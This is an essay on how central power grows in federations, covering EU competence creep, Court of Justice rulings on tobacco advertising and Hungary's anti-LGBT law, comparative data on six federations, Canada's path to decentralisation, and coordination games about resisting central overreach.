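The Commission drew up a technical-looking list of laws that would complete the single market by the end of 1992. In the Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, governments agreed to pass most of them by a weighted majority. The Act's main provision is now Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to help establish the internal market and make it function. Margaret Thatcher called the Act a "modest step forward", and British and French ministers assured their parliaments that the Luxembourg veto survived. Governments also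 added a clause that let an outvoted member keep stricter rules in some circumstances. Weiler expected the clause to matter little, because the hardest disputes would come from members that wanted no rule at all.

Governments let the boundaries of the Community's powers blur while each could still block any law. They then gave up the veto over a large part of those powers without redrawing the boundaries. Article 352 still requires unanimity, and Garben adds that Germany's Constitutional Court now requires approval from both houses of the German parliament before the government can agree to its use. But Article 114 is so broad that legislators seldom need Article 352. They have used Article 114 for laws on tobacco and mobile phone charges, and it is the main basis of the EU's AI Act.

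### Spillover, and the uses of Brussels

The political scientist Ernst Haas had offered an explanation for this kind of growth in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the Community's predecessor for coal and steel. When governments jointly manage one sector, they meet problems they can solve only by jointly managing neighbouring sectors too. A common market in coal achieves little if railways charge more to carry foreign coal. Businesses, unions and officials who gain from the first step then press for the next. Haas called this spillover. De Gaulle's boycott and the stagnation of the 1970s seemed to refute the theory, and in 1975 Haas himself described theories of regional integration as obsolescent. But by 1991 Weiler thought the single market programme had produced something resembling spillover.

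Spillover explains the pressure for more central power, but not why legal limits failed to contain it. Garben argues that the EU's most important powers are defined by an aim, such as free movement, rather than a subject, such as health, so they can apply to any subject. The EU can therefore pass a law on patients who seek treatment in another country, even though members run their own health services. The Court even let the EU require members to punish pollution through criminal law when the EU had no specific power over criminal law. Garben doubts that a more careful list of subjects would prevent this, since almost any useful rule touches several of them.

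Her other explanation concerns national governments. Political scientists say that a minister who negotiates at home and abroad at the same time is playing a two-level game, and can use each negotiation to gain an advantage in the other. A government may agree to an unpopular reform in Brussels and then present it to its own parliament as an obligation. It may also decline to defend a national practice before the Court, so that the judges abolish a practice that ministers did not dare to abolish themselves. Voters who object will find it hard to tell whom to blame.

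Unlike most critics, Garben concludes from this that laws passed under broad clauses such as Article 114 are the least troubling form of competence creep, because national ministers, the European Parliament and national parliaments all have a part in them. Court rulings concern her more. If the Court bases a decision on the treaties themselves, ordinary legislation cannot reverse it, and changing the treaties requires every member's agreement. A ruling may also strike down a national rule on a subject that the EU has no power, or no majority, to regulate, which leaves the subject unregulated.

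### The law that went too far

In 2000 the Court for the first time annulled a harmonising law for exceeding the EU's powers. The law was the 1998 ban on tobacco advertising mentioned earlier. The treaties forbid the EU to harmonise national laws under its health powers, so legislators had based the ban on its internal market powers. Germany lost the vote and went to court. Weatherill, in *The Limits of Legislative Harmonization Ten Years after Tobacco Advertising* (2011), notes that such a challenge had been unlikely before 1987, when no harmonising law could pass without every government's consent. Majority voting gave outvoted governments a reason to sue.

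The judges asked how each part of the ban would help the market. A magazine with cigarette advertisements might be legal in one country and illegal in the next, so a common rule for the press could help magazines circulate across borders. Some common rules on sponsorship could also be justified, because sports events were moving to countries with looser laws. But the directive also banned advertisements in cinemas, on posters, and on parasols and ashtrays in cafés. These bans did not make it easier to trade in posters, parasols or ashtrays. The Court annulled the whole directive and declared that the treaty gave the EU no general power to regulate the internal market.

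The ruling narrowed the EU's next attempt. The 2003 directive covered the press, radio, online services and cross-border sponsorship, but not local posters or cinemas. Germany challenged that directive too and lost in 2006, but it still allowed cigarette billboards until 2022, when a ban passed by its own parliament took effect.

The ruling proved weak as a general limit, much like *Lopez*, the American case about guns near schools. Under the Court's test, a law must "genuinely" aim to improve the market. Differences between national rules must have a "direct" effect on the market or distort competition to an "appreciable" extent, and if the law is meant to prevent future obstacles to trade, these must be "likely". Weatherill observes that legislators can put all of these words into the introduction to a law, and that judges then have almost no basis for contradicting them. It is hard to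 show, for example, that a predicted obstacle is unlikely. He says the Court's decisions have become a "drafting guide", and nearly all the later challenges he surveyed had failed.

The Commission redrafted the first tobacco directive more than once to stress the market and play down health. The judges knew this but chose to examine what the directive would do rather than why its drafters wanted it. Once a law passes the market test, legislators may choose its content on health grounds, and may even ban a product. In 2004 the Court upheld a ban on selling most kinds of oral tobacco everywhere in the EU except Sweden, as a measure to improve the functioning of the market.

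The subsidiarity test has added little constraint here. As Vėlyvytė explains, the Court reasons that only the EU can adopt a common rule for all its members. The EU therefore always passes the test when the goal is a common rule.

Weatherill blames much of this on the treaty rather than on ambitious judges. The treaty granted a power defined by its purpose, and a court policing such a power tends to check how legislators describe their purposes. The same would be true of a world body empowered to do whatever "genuinely" protects people's freedom to leave.

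### Is the charge against the Court overstated?

Koen Lenaerts, the Court's president, called judicial creep a myth in a 2022 speech, later published as *The broadening of EU competences through the case law of the Court*. He discussed rulings in which the Court had been careful about the limits of EU power and, by Vėlyvytė's account, denied that it was "a biased promoter of EU competences". He has more evidence on his side than critics tend to admit. Besides the tobacco ruling, the Court struck out parts of a directive on minimum wages in 2025.

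Members also made many of the changes openly. In *The Lisbon Treaty*, the legal scholar Paul Craig calls the judges only one factor in the growth of EU power and gives the members' own choices equal weight. After long negotiations, the members amended the treaties to cover the environment, culture, health, consumer protection, employment and vocational training. They also accepted a great deal of legislation in the Council, where their ministers vote.

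Spieker (2025) offers a more fundamental defence in *Competence Confusions*. He argues that the division of powers determines what the EU may legislate about, but does not release members from promises they have already made, which bind them whatever subject they are dealing with. Critics often say that the Court may not apply EU law to a subject that members have kept for themselves, which in his view confuses these two questions. On his reading, the principle of conferred powers was meant to restrain the EU's legislators and executive. Judges are instead required to interpret the law by accepted methods, and may neither legislate nor rewrite the treaties.

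One of Spieker's examples is the *Kreil* case of 2000. Germany barred women from military posts involving the use of weapons, and several governments argued that defence lay outside European law. The Court applied a directive on equal treatment at work and found the exclusion disproportionate. A former German defence minister called the ruling a clear breach of competence. If Spieker is right, the Court stayed within its competence, because Germany still organised its own army but had to do so within a sex discrimination law it had agreed to.

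This is a persuasive legal answer to anyone who accuses the Court of acting illegally, but it does not show that members have kept control of the subjects reserved to them. Spieker quotes with approval Lenaerts's remark, made some 35 years ago, that there is "no nucleus of sovereignty" that members can invoke against the Community. Critics describe the same situation and deplore it. Vėlyvytė, for example, wants the Court to give more weight to members' reserved powers when it decides whether their restrictions on free movement are justified. The two sides disagree more about whether members consented to the reach of EU law than about how far it extends.

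### From broadcasting to human dignity

The Hungarian case brings these developments together. In June 2021 Hungary's parliament passed a law presented in its title as tougher action against paedophile offenders. It also barred people from giving under-18s any content that "promotes or portrays" homosexuality, gender reassignment or a departure from the sex assigned at birth. The restrictions covered advertising, the media and schools, and television channels could show the affected programmes only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. The Commission sued Hungary in December 2022. Sixteen other member states and the European Parliament supported the Commission, more than in any earlier action of this kind, according to *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable* (Río Santos, 2026).

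The Court of Justice of the European Union sat with all its judges, which it does only for cases of exceptional importance. It began with the right of broadcasters, advertisers and online companies to offer their services across the EU. The Hungarian law limited what they could produce and distribute. Member states may restrict services to protect children. *Values of the European Union* (2026), the Court's press release on the judgment, stresses that member states have some freedom to decide what harms minors, because the EU has not harmonised the rules on this.

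Hungary was restricting a freedom guaranteed by EU law, so its reasons had to respect the Charter, which prohibits discrimination based on sexual orientation. The Hungarian law treated any portrayal of homosexuality as harmful to children, whatever its content. In the Court's view, this preferred some identities over others and violated the essence of the prohibition, so nothing could justify it. Hungary also relied on the right of parents to educate their children according to their own convictions. The Court answered that a general restriction on broadcasting took that choice away from parents.

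The year before, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta had noted in her advice to the Court that Hungary offered no evidence of harm to children's development, and concluded that the ban rested on a value judgment. Hungary's defenders could reply that communities legislate on value judgments all the time, and that moral questions are left to them largely so that they can.

The judges then found that the law directly breached several Charter rights, including those to private life and freedom of expression. It also violated human dignity, a finding the Court had never made against a member before. The law's title linked gay and transgender people with convicted paedophiles, and its restrictions kept them out of public view. The Court called the result social "invisibility".

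The Court turned last to Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists the values on which the EU is founded: human dignity, freedom, democracy, equality, the rule of law and human rights, including the rights of minorities. The Court had used Article 2 before to help interpret more specific rules, but this was the first time it found that a member had breached the article itself. Such a breach must be "manifest and particularly serious". Breaking a law that puts the values into effect is not enough, and breaking several Charter rights is only an indication of such a breach. Hungary's law met this standard because it was a coordinated series of discriminatory measures.

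Hungary's remaining defence relied on another article of the same treaty, which obliges the EU to respect its members' national identities. Hungary's constitution protects children's right to an identity matching their sex at birth and calls for education based on Christian culture. The Court replied that the treaty protects only views of national identity that are consistent with Article 2, and it did not weigh Hungary's national identity against that article.

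### What judges and critics made of it

Lucia Serena Rossi, a judge at the Court until 2024, welcomed the judgment in *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, an analysis for the Swedish research institute SIEPS. She describes its reasoning as a crescendo from market to rights to values, in which services law "opens the door" to the Charter. She praises the high threshold for breaching Article 2, which she thinks protects national sovereignty and the principle of conferred powers. Only rules that produce massive, systematic violations would meet it, though a single act of discrimination may breach the Charter. She also thinks Article 2 gives the EU no new subject on which to legislate.

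Rossi's doubts mostly concern the first step. The only reason the Court gave for bringing schools under the rules for online services was that Hungary had not shown that teaching could never take place electronically. She worries that on this reasoning almost any national rule about education could count as a restriction on services. She also finds that the judges often barely explained why Hungary's measures were disproportionate, and that the meaning of "manifest and particularly serious" remains unclear.

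The argument about electronic teaching resembles the one in the American case that brought a local barbecue restaurant under federal law because of the meat it served. In both cases the judges had a strong moral reason to intervene and used an economic connection to do so. An important difference is that Congress had passed a law against segregation in restaurants, whereas the EU had passed none on what schools may teach about homosexuality.

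Some scholars accept the outcome but reject the Court's reasoning. Martijn van den Brink, in Verfassungsblog's *A Constitutional Court without a Constitutional Compass* (2026), calls the Article 2 finding political, poorly reasoned and unnecessary, since the law would have been struck down without it. He suspects that fifteen years ago the judges would have answered "of course not" if asked whether they could enforce Article 2 by itself. He adds that the drafting notes the Court relied on tied sanctions to a different procedure, in Article 7 of the treaty. That procedure lets governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of the values, but only after every other government agrees that there has been one.

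Lena Kaiser replies in Verfassungsblog's *Heavy Artillery, Light Reasoning* (2026) that nothing in the treaties makes Article 7 the only remedy, and that if it were, members could break the values with little risk. The Commission began Article 7 proceedings against Poland in 2017, and the European Parliament did so against Hungary in 2018, but the other governments never came close to imposing sanctions. Kaiser also argues that a country accepts a lasting standard when it joins and cannot later lower it for itself. But she too finds the judges' reasoning thin, and regrets that they ignored the different tests supporting governments had proposed.

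Conservative critics object to the Court's role altogether. Nicolas Bauer of the European Centre for Law and Justice, a Christian advocacy group, argues that the Court has made itself the "arbiter" of national laws and constitutional identities. He reasons in *Is Wokism One of the European Fundamental Union's Values?* (2026) that values as vague as those in Article 2 mean whatever the judges decide, so a court enforcing them exercises moral authority. The Catholic Herald (2026) reported similar fears that elected governments were losing room to legislate on family life, education and public morality. Rossi concluded that the Court does not decide which national identities are right. It leaves members to define their identities and only refuses to accept them as an excuse for the gravest breaches. That distinction offers little comfort to a government whose idea of its identity is in dispute.

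Hungary agreed to the values in the present Article 2 when it became the first country to ratify the Lisbon Treaty. But it did not clearly agree that judges would enforce them directly, since the treaty's own procedure left the decision to governments. Direct enforcement, the last step, was creep to that extent, though the Court confined it to extreme cases. The earlier steps matter more for anyone designing a thin global layer. Services law and the Charter were enough to defeat the Hungarian law, and the same reasoning applies to much less extreme measures. The Court had already dealt with same-sex marriage and abortion in cases about free movement.

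The new finding may still have consequences of its own. In March 2025 Hungary had extended the restrictions to public assemblies, which amounted to a ban on Pride marches. In *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, a briefing for the European Parliament, De Groot (2026) concludes that this would also breach Article 2. Rossi can imagine the Court using Article 2 against a member that abolished free elections, even if no other EU law applied.

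The Court cannot impose such a judgment by force. If a member does not comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for fines. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said his government would not comply, but he had just lost an election, and his successor, Péter Magyar, planned to repeal the law.

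## Do all federations centralise, and why?

The United States and the EU are famous for the growth of their central bodies, which makes them poor evidence of how common such growth is. A dataset that follows six federations from their founding to 2010 gives a fairer picture. The centre gained power over law-making in the United States, Switzerland, Australia, Germany and India, while the provinces gained a little in Canada.

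### Scoring who decides

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues describe the De/Centralisation Dataset in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (2019). They divided the work of government into 22 fields, including schools, policing, criminal law, health care, language, the media and currency. For each field, they gave one score every ten years for who makes the laws and another for who carries them out. A score of 7 means the members alone control the field, 4 means the members and the centre control it equally, and 1 means the centre alone controls it. Five more scores cover money: how much of their revenue the members raise themselves, how freely they may tax, how freely they may borrow, how much they depend on conditional grants, and how strict the conditions are. The dataset contains 3,871 observations.

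The scores describe practice as well as constitutional wording, which makes the dataset useful for studying competence creep. If a constitution lets both levels legislate on a subject, but a detailed central law leaves the members little to decide, the members' score falls. The researchers based the scores on statutes, court rulings, financial data and earlier scholarship. They rated their confidence in each score and asked outside experts to check the scores.

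*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (2019), by the same group, reports that every change in law-making power in Australia and Switzerland favoured the centre, as did 89 per cent of the changes in the United States. By 2010 five of the six federations had an average law-making score of about 3, which means that the centre predominated, while Canada's average was a full point higher.

| Federation | Founded | Changes in law-making power | Main means of change |
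|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1789 | 89% towards the centre | Court rulings, central framework laws and, to a lesser extent, conditional grants |
| Switzerland | 1848 | All towards the centre | Constitutional amendments, central framework laws |
| Canada | 1867 | Mixed, with a small net gain for the provinces | Court rulings, ordinary laws |
| Australia | 1901 | All towards the centre | Conditional grants, court rulings |
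| Germany | 1949 | Towards the centre at first, then very slightly back after 1980 | Constitutional amendments, ordinary laws |
| India | 1950 | Towards the centre at first, then very slightly back after 1980 | Constitutional amendments, court rulings |

The centre gained most in social welfare, environmental protection and agriculture. Schools and policing were still the least centralised fields in 2010, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants communities to settle moral questions themselves. But outside Canada, the members had lost power even in those fields.

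Members generally lost more power over making laws than over carrying them out or raising money. Dardanelli and Mueller, in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848–2010*, found that the Swiss cantons kept considerable control of administration and especially their finances, while the federal government took over much of the law-making. Mueller and Fenna (2022), in *Dual versus Administrative Federalism*, used the dataset to trace the same change elsewhere. As the centre makes more policy, the members spend more of their time applying central laws. A member can therefore have plenty of money and busy officials but few decisions of its own to make. Someone who judged whether a global layer had stayed thin by its budget and staff could miss most of the change.

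Much of this centralisation was done openly rather than by creep. For more than a century and a half, Switzerland centralised mainly through repeated constitutional amendments, which need the approval of a majority of voters and a majority of cantons. In the United States and Australia, judges and conditional grants played a much larger part. The dataset shows that central bodies usually gain power, but finding out whether anyone agreed to the transfer requires looking at how they gained it.

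### How small steps add up

More than three-quarters of the changes in law-making power moved a score by a single point. A simple calculation illustrates how far such steps can go. Suppose that in each decade a field has a 15 per cent chance of moving one point towards the centre and a 2 per cent chance of moving one point back. The expected shift over 20 decades is:

20 × (0.15 − 0.02) = 2.6 points towards the centre

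These chances are invented, although they imply that 88 per cent of all moves favour the centre, which is close to the American figure. A field that began at 7, under the members' sole control, would end up on average at about 4.4, not far from equal control. (The true average would be slightly lower, because a field at 7 has no room to move back.)

People living through this drift might hardly notice it, because in any one decade a given field has an 83 per cent chance of not moving at all. Across 22 fields, about three would move one point towards the centre each decade, and one would move back every 20 to 25 years. Over two centuries, though, only about 4 per cent of fields would never move towards the centre.

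In this calculation, halving the chance of a centralising step, from 15 to 7.5 per cent, would cut the expected shift to 1.1 points. Raising the chance of a step back from 2 to 10 per cent instead would cut it to 1 point. The founders of a thin global layer would therefore have as much reason to make centralising steps easy to reverse as to make them hard to take.

Real federations change less regularly than this. Changes clustered in Switzerland in the 1870s, in the United States in the 1930s and again in the 1970s and 1980s, and in Australia in the 1970s. Other decades had no changes.

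### What moved power to the centre

Dardanelli and colleagues drew up 23 hypotheses about why federations centralise or decentralise and compared them with the six histories. They found support for four main influences.

Economic integration is one cause of centralisation. As railways, national firms and mobile workers connect a federation's members, each member's laws affect more people elsewhere, and businesses tend to prefer one set of rules to many. But the effect has varied between countries. Cars led to more central control of road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada, and the growth of the media led to centralisation in Switzerland but not in Germany.

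Identity also mattered, because people who feel they belong to the federation more than to their own state or canton are readier to let the centre decide. Switzerland and India each developed a common national identity despite having several languages, so a shared language is not essential. Canada's common identity is weaker than theirs because many Quebecers regard Quebec as a nation in its own right.

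Voters also came to expect much more from government. Few people in 1800 thought any government should insure them against unemployment. Once people expected this, many wanted similar benefits across the country, and the centre usually had more money to provide them.

Finally, judges' views made a large difference in Australia, Canada and the United States, where courts made the final decisions on the division of powers. Dardanelli and colleagues add that courts seldom stray far from public opinion or from what most elected politicians want, so judges are a weaker independent cause than the court cases alone might suggest.

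Economic and social change altered what people wanted from the centre, and politicians responded. Where the economy was less integrated or people were more attached to their own province, the same changes led to less centralisation.

Wars and depressions contributed less to centralisation than scholars had expected. Some bursts of centralisation coincided with them, but many steps came in calm periods, and central governments sometimes gave back much of the power they had taken in wartime. Crises may centralise power more where nobody can restrain the leader. 50 Shades of Federalism's *De-federalization, Re-centralisation and Re-authoritarianisation in Russia* describes a series of crises that each strengthened the Russian presidency, and blames the federal authorities for causing them.

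The evidence gave little support to the hypotheses about constitutional design. Members in Australia, Switzerland and the United States hold the residual powers and lost a great deal of power, whereas Canada's provinces lack them and gained slightly, the opposite of what scholars had expected. Australia centralised heavily even though it has only six states, and scholars had expected a small number of large members to limit centralisation. Letting voters decide on constitutional amendments, as Australia and Switzerland do, did not generally limit it either. Dardanelli and colleagues conclude that institutions affected the means by which power moved but had little influence on the direction or the amount.

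This is discouraging for anyone drafting a charter for a thin global layer, because the obvious safeguard is a clause reserving all other powers to the communities. Such clauses may still help. Australian and Swiss voters blocked some proposals, and both countries might have centralised further without those votes. But the clauses were clearly not enough to prevent centralisation. *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, similarly concludes from nine country studies that federal checks depend on cultural and social foundations that neither drafters nor courts can reliably provide.

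Most people feel much more attached to their own country or community than to the world as a whole, so they would probably be slow to hand a global layer more power. But the layer's main task, helping people to move, could encourage centralisation. Dardanelli and colleagues expected growing mobility to put pressure on members' separate rules, particularly in education and law.

### Why Canada went the other way

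Canada's founders tried to build a strong centre. They negotiated in the 1860s, when the American Civil War had just damaged federalism's reputation. John A. Macdonald, later the first prime minister, would have preferred a single government for the whole country. His ally George-Étienne Cartier wanted French-speaking Catholics to have a province of their own, where they could protect their way of life.

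The British North America Act of 1867 gave Cartier his province, but it also let the federal government control it. As Simeon and Papillon explain in *Canada*, the federal government could strike down any provincial law. It appointed a lieutenant-governor in each province, who could hold back bills for federal approval. It could take over local works by declaring them federal, and it could legislate for the "Peace, Order and good Government of Canada" on anything the Act did not assign exclusively to the provinces. The provinces could levy only direct taxes, so they could not collect customs duties, which then brought in most of the revenue. The constitutional scholar K. C. Wheare called the arrangement "quasi-federal".

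Canada's federal trade power proved "much more limited than its American cousin", in the words of the lawyer Peter Hogg. The Canadian and American texts in 1867 had suggested that Canada would become the more centralised country. The Canadian Act put "the regulation of trade and commerce" under federal control, without the limits written into the US Commerce Clause. But judges left trade within a province to that province, partly because the Act also gave the provinces power over "property and civil rights". Simeon and Papillon call the distinction between trade within a province and trade across its borders economically dubious but politically important. American judges had abandoned a similar distinction by 1942.

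The most important of these judges sat on the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, a British body in London that was Canada's final court of appeal until 1949. Knopff and Sayers note that it policed the division of powers between the federal government and the provinces. It came to treat the clause on peace, order and good government as little more than an emergency power. In 1925 it ruled that a federal law on industrial disputes intruded on provincial matters. With that ruling, employment relations went from an exclusively federal field to an almost exclusively provincial one, which is one of the few large jumps in the dataset.

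In *The Attorney General of Canada v The Attorney General of Ontario* (1937), the Judicial Committee also held that the federal government could sign international treaties on provincial subjects such as working hours, but that only the provinces could pass the laws to carry them out. Otherwise the federal government could have gained control of any provincial subject by finding another country willing to make a treaty about it.

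Lecours and Béland (2023), in *Federalismo e políticas públicas no Canadá*, agree with the political scientist Alan Cairns that judges from outside the federation helped Canada's provinces but did not by themselves change the country's course. Hardly anyone was organising in favour of a strong central government. Ontario, where opposition to the union had been weakest, led a movement for provincial rights for about thirty years. In 1887 the premiers of Ontario and Quebec called the first conference of provinces and used it to attack federal dominance. In the 1920s Prime Minister Mackenzie King avoided new federal social programmes for fear of angering Quebec. The federal government still has the constitutional power to strike down provincial laws but no longer uses it.

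Canada did centralise during the Depression and the Second World War. The federal government took over personal and corporate income taxes during the war and paid the provinces grants in return. It also wanted to run unemployment insurance, which required a constitutional amendment. Every province agreed in 1940, but only because Quebec's most nationalist party had lost power the year before. Centralisation continued for about two decades after the war.

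Quebec did the most to end it. During the "Quiet Revolution" of the 1960s, Quebec nationalists turned from defending a conservative Catholic society to building a modern French-speaking one, and they wanted a strong provincial government to do it. Quebec set up its own pension plan and demanded more control of immigration. The Parti Québécois, which wanted independence, won power in 1976 and held referendums in 1980 and 1995, losing the second very narrowly. After the close result, the federal government handed most job training to the provinces.

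Other provinces made demands too. Alberta fought for control of its oil and gas, and in 1982 a constitutional amendment strengthened the provinces' power over natural resources. Provincial politicians were freer to resist than those in many other federations because most provincial parties are separate from the federal ones. The federal government also loosened the conditions on its grants. By the mid-2000s, according to Simeon and Papillon, federal transfers made up 13 per cent of provincial revenue, compared with 30 per cent for the American states.

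The overall change was modest. Nine of the 22 fields moved towards the provinces, five moved towards the centre and eight stayed where they were. The five included social welfare and language, which matter a great deal in Canada. Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau hoped that a national bill of rights would help hold the country together, and since 1982 the Charter of Rights and Freedoms has required provinces to offer schooling in the language of their English- or French-speaking minority. As in Europe, a list of rights limited what members could decide about their schools. Many scholars in Quebec reject the idea that Canada decentralised, pointing to decades of federal spending on subjects that the constitution gives to the provinces.

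Lecours (2019), in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Canada, 1867–2010*, attributes Canada's unusual path mainly to its regional diversity, above all Quebec nationalism, and to its centralised start. The centralised start mattered because it left more room for power to move to the provinces. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada began as the most centralised of the four older federations and ended as the least centralised of all six.

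### The federations that are missing

The dataset has weaknesses that make centralisation look more inevitable than it is. The most serious is the choice of cases. Dardanelli and colleagues chose federations that were long-lived, constitutionally stable and continuously democratic. They had a good reason, since they wanted to see how power moves without coups or revolutions. But this excludes the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia, which all broke up in the early 1990s, and the West Indies Federation, which lasted only from 1958 to 1962.

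In those federations power ended up entirely with the members. The six that survived probably had more shared identity and closer economic ties than those that failed, both of which the researchers also associate with centralisation. So the data show where power tends to go in a federation that holds together. They are much weaker evidence about a new union of communities that have little in common, which might well fall apart before it centralised.

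The scale also makes a finding of centralisation more likely. The United States and Switzerland began with many fields at or near 7, and a field at 7 can move only towards the centre. A thin global layer would start with nearly every field at 7, so the first change in almost any of them would give the layer more power.

Six cases are also too few to separate the causes. Canada differs from Australia in its national identities, founding text, history of court rulings and party system, and no statistical method can tell from two countries which difference mattered most. Dardanelli and colleagues say they could assess the causes only qualitatively, and they accept that the scoring is partly subjective. Outside experts checked the scores, but they had probably read much of the same scholarship, which had long held that federations centralise. The averages also count every field equally, so a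 point lost on farming weighs as much as a point lost on schools.

### Coups, cycles and threats to leave

Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues later filled part of the gap in *Authoritarianism, democracy and de/Centralization in federations* (2023), which scored Argentina, Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Pakistan every year from the start of each federation to 2020. All five had moved between democracy and authoritarian rule. This time they also recorded whether members could choose their own governments, because military rulers often abolished elected provincial institutions.

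All five federations centralised their law-making over the whole period. The average increase per field was 2.38 points in Argentina but only 0.36 in Pakistan. They centralised much less steadily than the stable democracies, with clear cycles of centralisation and decentralisation. Between 1970 and 2020 all five became less centralised in policy, even as their economies opened to the world. Pakistan amended its constitution in 2010 to give its provinces more power, and by 2020 they had more control over law-making than the members of any of the six stable democracies except Canada. Centralisation can therefore be reversed, although in these countries the reversals often accompanied a change of regime or of economic ideology.

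Dictators did not always centralise. Nigeria's military rulers centralised heavily between 1966 and 1978, but the regime that ruled Argentina from 1955 to 1957 returned powers over policy to the provinces, because it wanted to undo the economic intervention of the ousted president, Juan Perón. In general, governments that wanted to direct the economy took power from the members, and governments that believed in free markets often gave some back. A global layer that aimed to plan or develop the world economy would be more likely to grow than one that did not, whoever ran it.

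The sharpest contrast with Canada is in the effect of threats to secede. Quebec's threat helped to restrain the Canadian government, but Biafra's attempt to leave Nigeria in 1967 and East Pakistan's attempt to leave Pakistan in 1971 both led to civil wars. Biafra lost and East Pakistan became Bangladesh, but both wars made it easier for the centre to take more power over the remaining members. Dardanelli and colleagues suggest that violence made the difference, because it turned a political dispute into a security crisis. A threat to secede seems to protect members only if the centre would rather make concessions, or let them go, than fight to keep them.

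## Which limits on central power have held?

Dardanelli and colleagues found that constitutional design had little influence on which way power moved. This is less surprising given that a written limit binds central officials only if somebody penalizes them for crossing it, which usually takes several members acting together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem among citizens who are affected unequally by a breach. A limit is self-enforcing when officials respect it because they expect to lose by crossing it.

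### A game with three communities

Suppose that communities A, B and C live under a central body. If the centre oversteps its limits, each community it targets loses 4. The communities then decide separately whether to resist. Resisting costs 1 whether or not it works, and the breach fails if at least two of them resist. If the centre targets all three, the results are:

| Number resisting | Result for each resister | Result for each of the others |
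|---|---|---|
| None | – | −4 |
| One | −5 | −4 |
| Two | −1 | 0 |
| Three | −1 | – |

Acquiescence is stable because each community loses 4 when nobody resists and would lose 5 if it resisted alone. Joint resistance by two communities is also stable, because either of them would lose 4 instead of 1 if it stopped. The third stays out and lets the other two take the loss from resisting. So the same communities, with the same charter, may defend a limit or abandon it, depending on what each expects the others to do.

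A constitution can shape those expectations. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, describe it as a coordinating device. Members agree in advance what counts as a breach, so each can expect the others to respond to one. This works best when a breach is easy to recognise. A test of degree, such as whether an activity "substantially" affects trade, works poorly because members can disagree about whether there has been a breach.

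The centre can also divide the communities. Suppose it takes 4 from A, gives 1 each to B and C, and keeps 2. If B helps A defeat the breach, B loses 1 by resisting and gets no gift, so it ends up at −1. If B does nothing, it ends up at +1. C faces the same choice. A cannot win alone, so it gives in. B would stay out even without the gift, since 0 is better than −1, but the gift also gives B a reason to support the breach.

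In 1832, South Carolina declared a federal tariff void because it protected northern manufacturers at the expense of southern planters. Several other southern states disliked the tariff, but none joined South Carolina, and Congress authorised President Andrew Jackson to collect it by force. Congress also agreed to lower the tariff gradually, so South Carolina gained something by resisting alone.

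Small breaches are harder to stop than large ones. If a breach takes only 0.5 from each community, they would lose more by resisting than they would save, even if resistance were certain to succeed. Eight such breaches take as much as one breach of 4, yet the communities may never find one worth fighting. Bednar (2008) similarly argues in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments is too damaging to deter minor breaches. This helps explain why central power so often grows in small steps.

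### What changes when the game repeats

Over many rounds, B has a reason to help A, because B could be the next target. Suppose the communities agree that the target and one neighbour will always resist. If either fails to, all resistance ends and the centre takes 4 from everyone each year. Helping A costs B 2 this year, counting the lost gift. Refusing costs B 4 in every later year. If each year matters to B only a fraction *d* as much as the year before, B will help when:

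4*d* / (1 − *d*) ≥ 2, which means *d* ≥ 1/3

That requires very little patience, but it also assumes that B fears for itself. If B expects the centre to keep robbing one randomly chosen community a year and paying the other two, its average loss is only two-thirds a year, and *d* must be at least 3/4. If B expects always to be one of the two that are paid, it will never help. This is a particular problem for communities with very different values. For example, a religious town may find it hard to imagine that a rule aimed at a free-love commune will one day apply to its own schools.

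The centre can also use repeated interaction to its advantage. In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) tested a version of Weingast's game on students at two universities. A leader could take 6 from one of two players, destroying half of it, and pass 1 to the other player. This breach failed only if both players resisted. Repetition reduced these breaches, but leaders still attempted them at least half the time.

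Leaders remembered which players had resisted them. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader committed breaches in at least six rounds. In nine of these games, the favoured player had resisted alone in the first round, and in eight of the nine the leader then made that player the victim. Favoured players resisted significantly more often when the experimenters hid the players' identities from the leader.

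Private messages between the players also helped. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), free-form messages raised the rate of successful joint resistance to 58 per cent, from 15 per cent with a more restricted form of communication. Students playing for small sums may behave differently from governments, but *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (Cason and Mui, 2015) found the same rates of resistance and breach whether each player was an individual or a group. Members of a federation would therefore benefit from a way to confer without the centre, as Canada's premiers began to do in 1887.

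Bednar (2008), in *Constituting the Robust Federation*, concludes that no safeguard is sufficient alone, but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. It is therefore useful to know which breaches each safeguard catches and which it misses.

### Forbidden subjects

Founders can list subjects that the centre may not regulate. The EU treaties, for example, let the EU set minimum standards for working conditions but exclude "pay" and the "right of association" from that power. In October 2022 the EU nevertheless adopted a directive on adequate minimum wages. Only Denmark and Sweden voted against it, as Hurst notes in *Minimum Wages in Soft Grasp*. Denmark has no statutory minimum wage, and agreements between unions and employers cover about 84 per cent of its workers.

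The directive regulated how governments make decisions about pay, without fixing any wages. *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of Social Constitutionalism* examines this technique in detail. Countries with a statutory minimum wage had to update it regularly and consider four factors, including purchasing power and productivity. They also had to judge it against reference values, such as 60 per cent of the median wage. Countries where collective agreements covered fewer than 80 per cent of workers had to draw up plans to raise that share.

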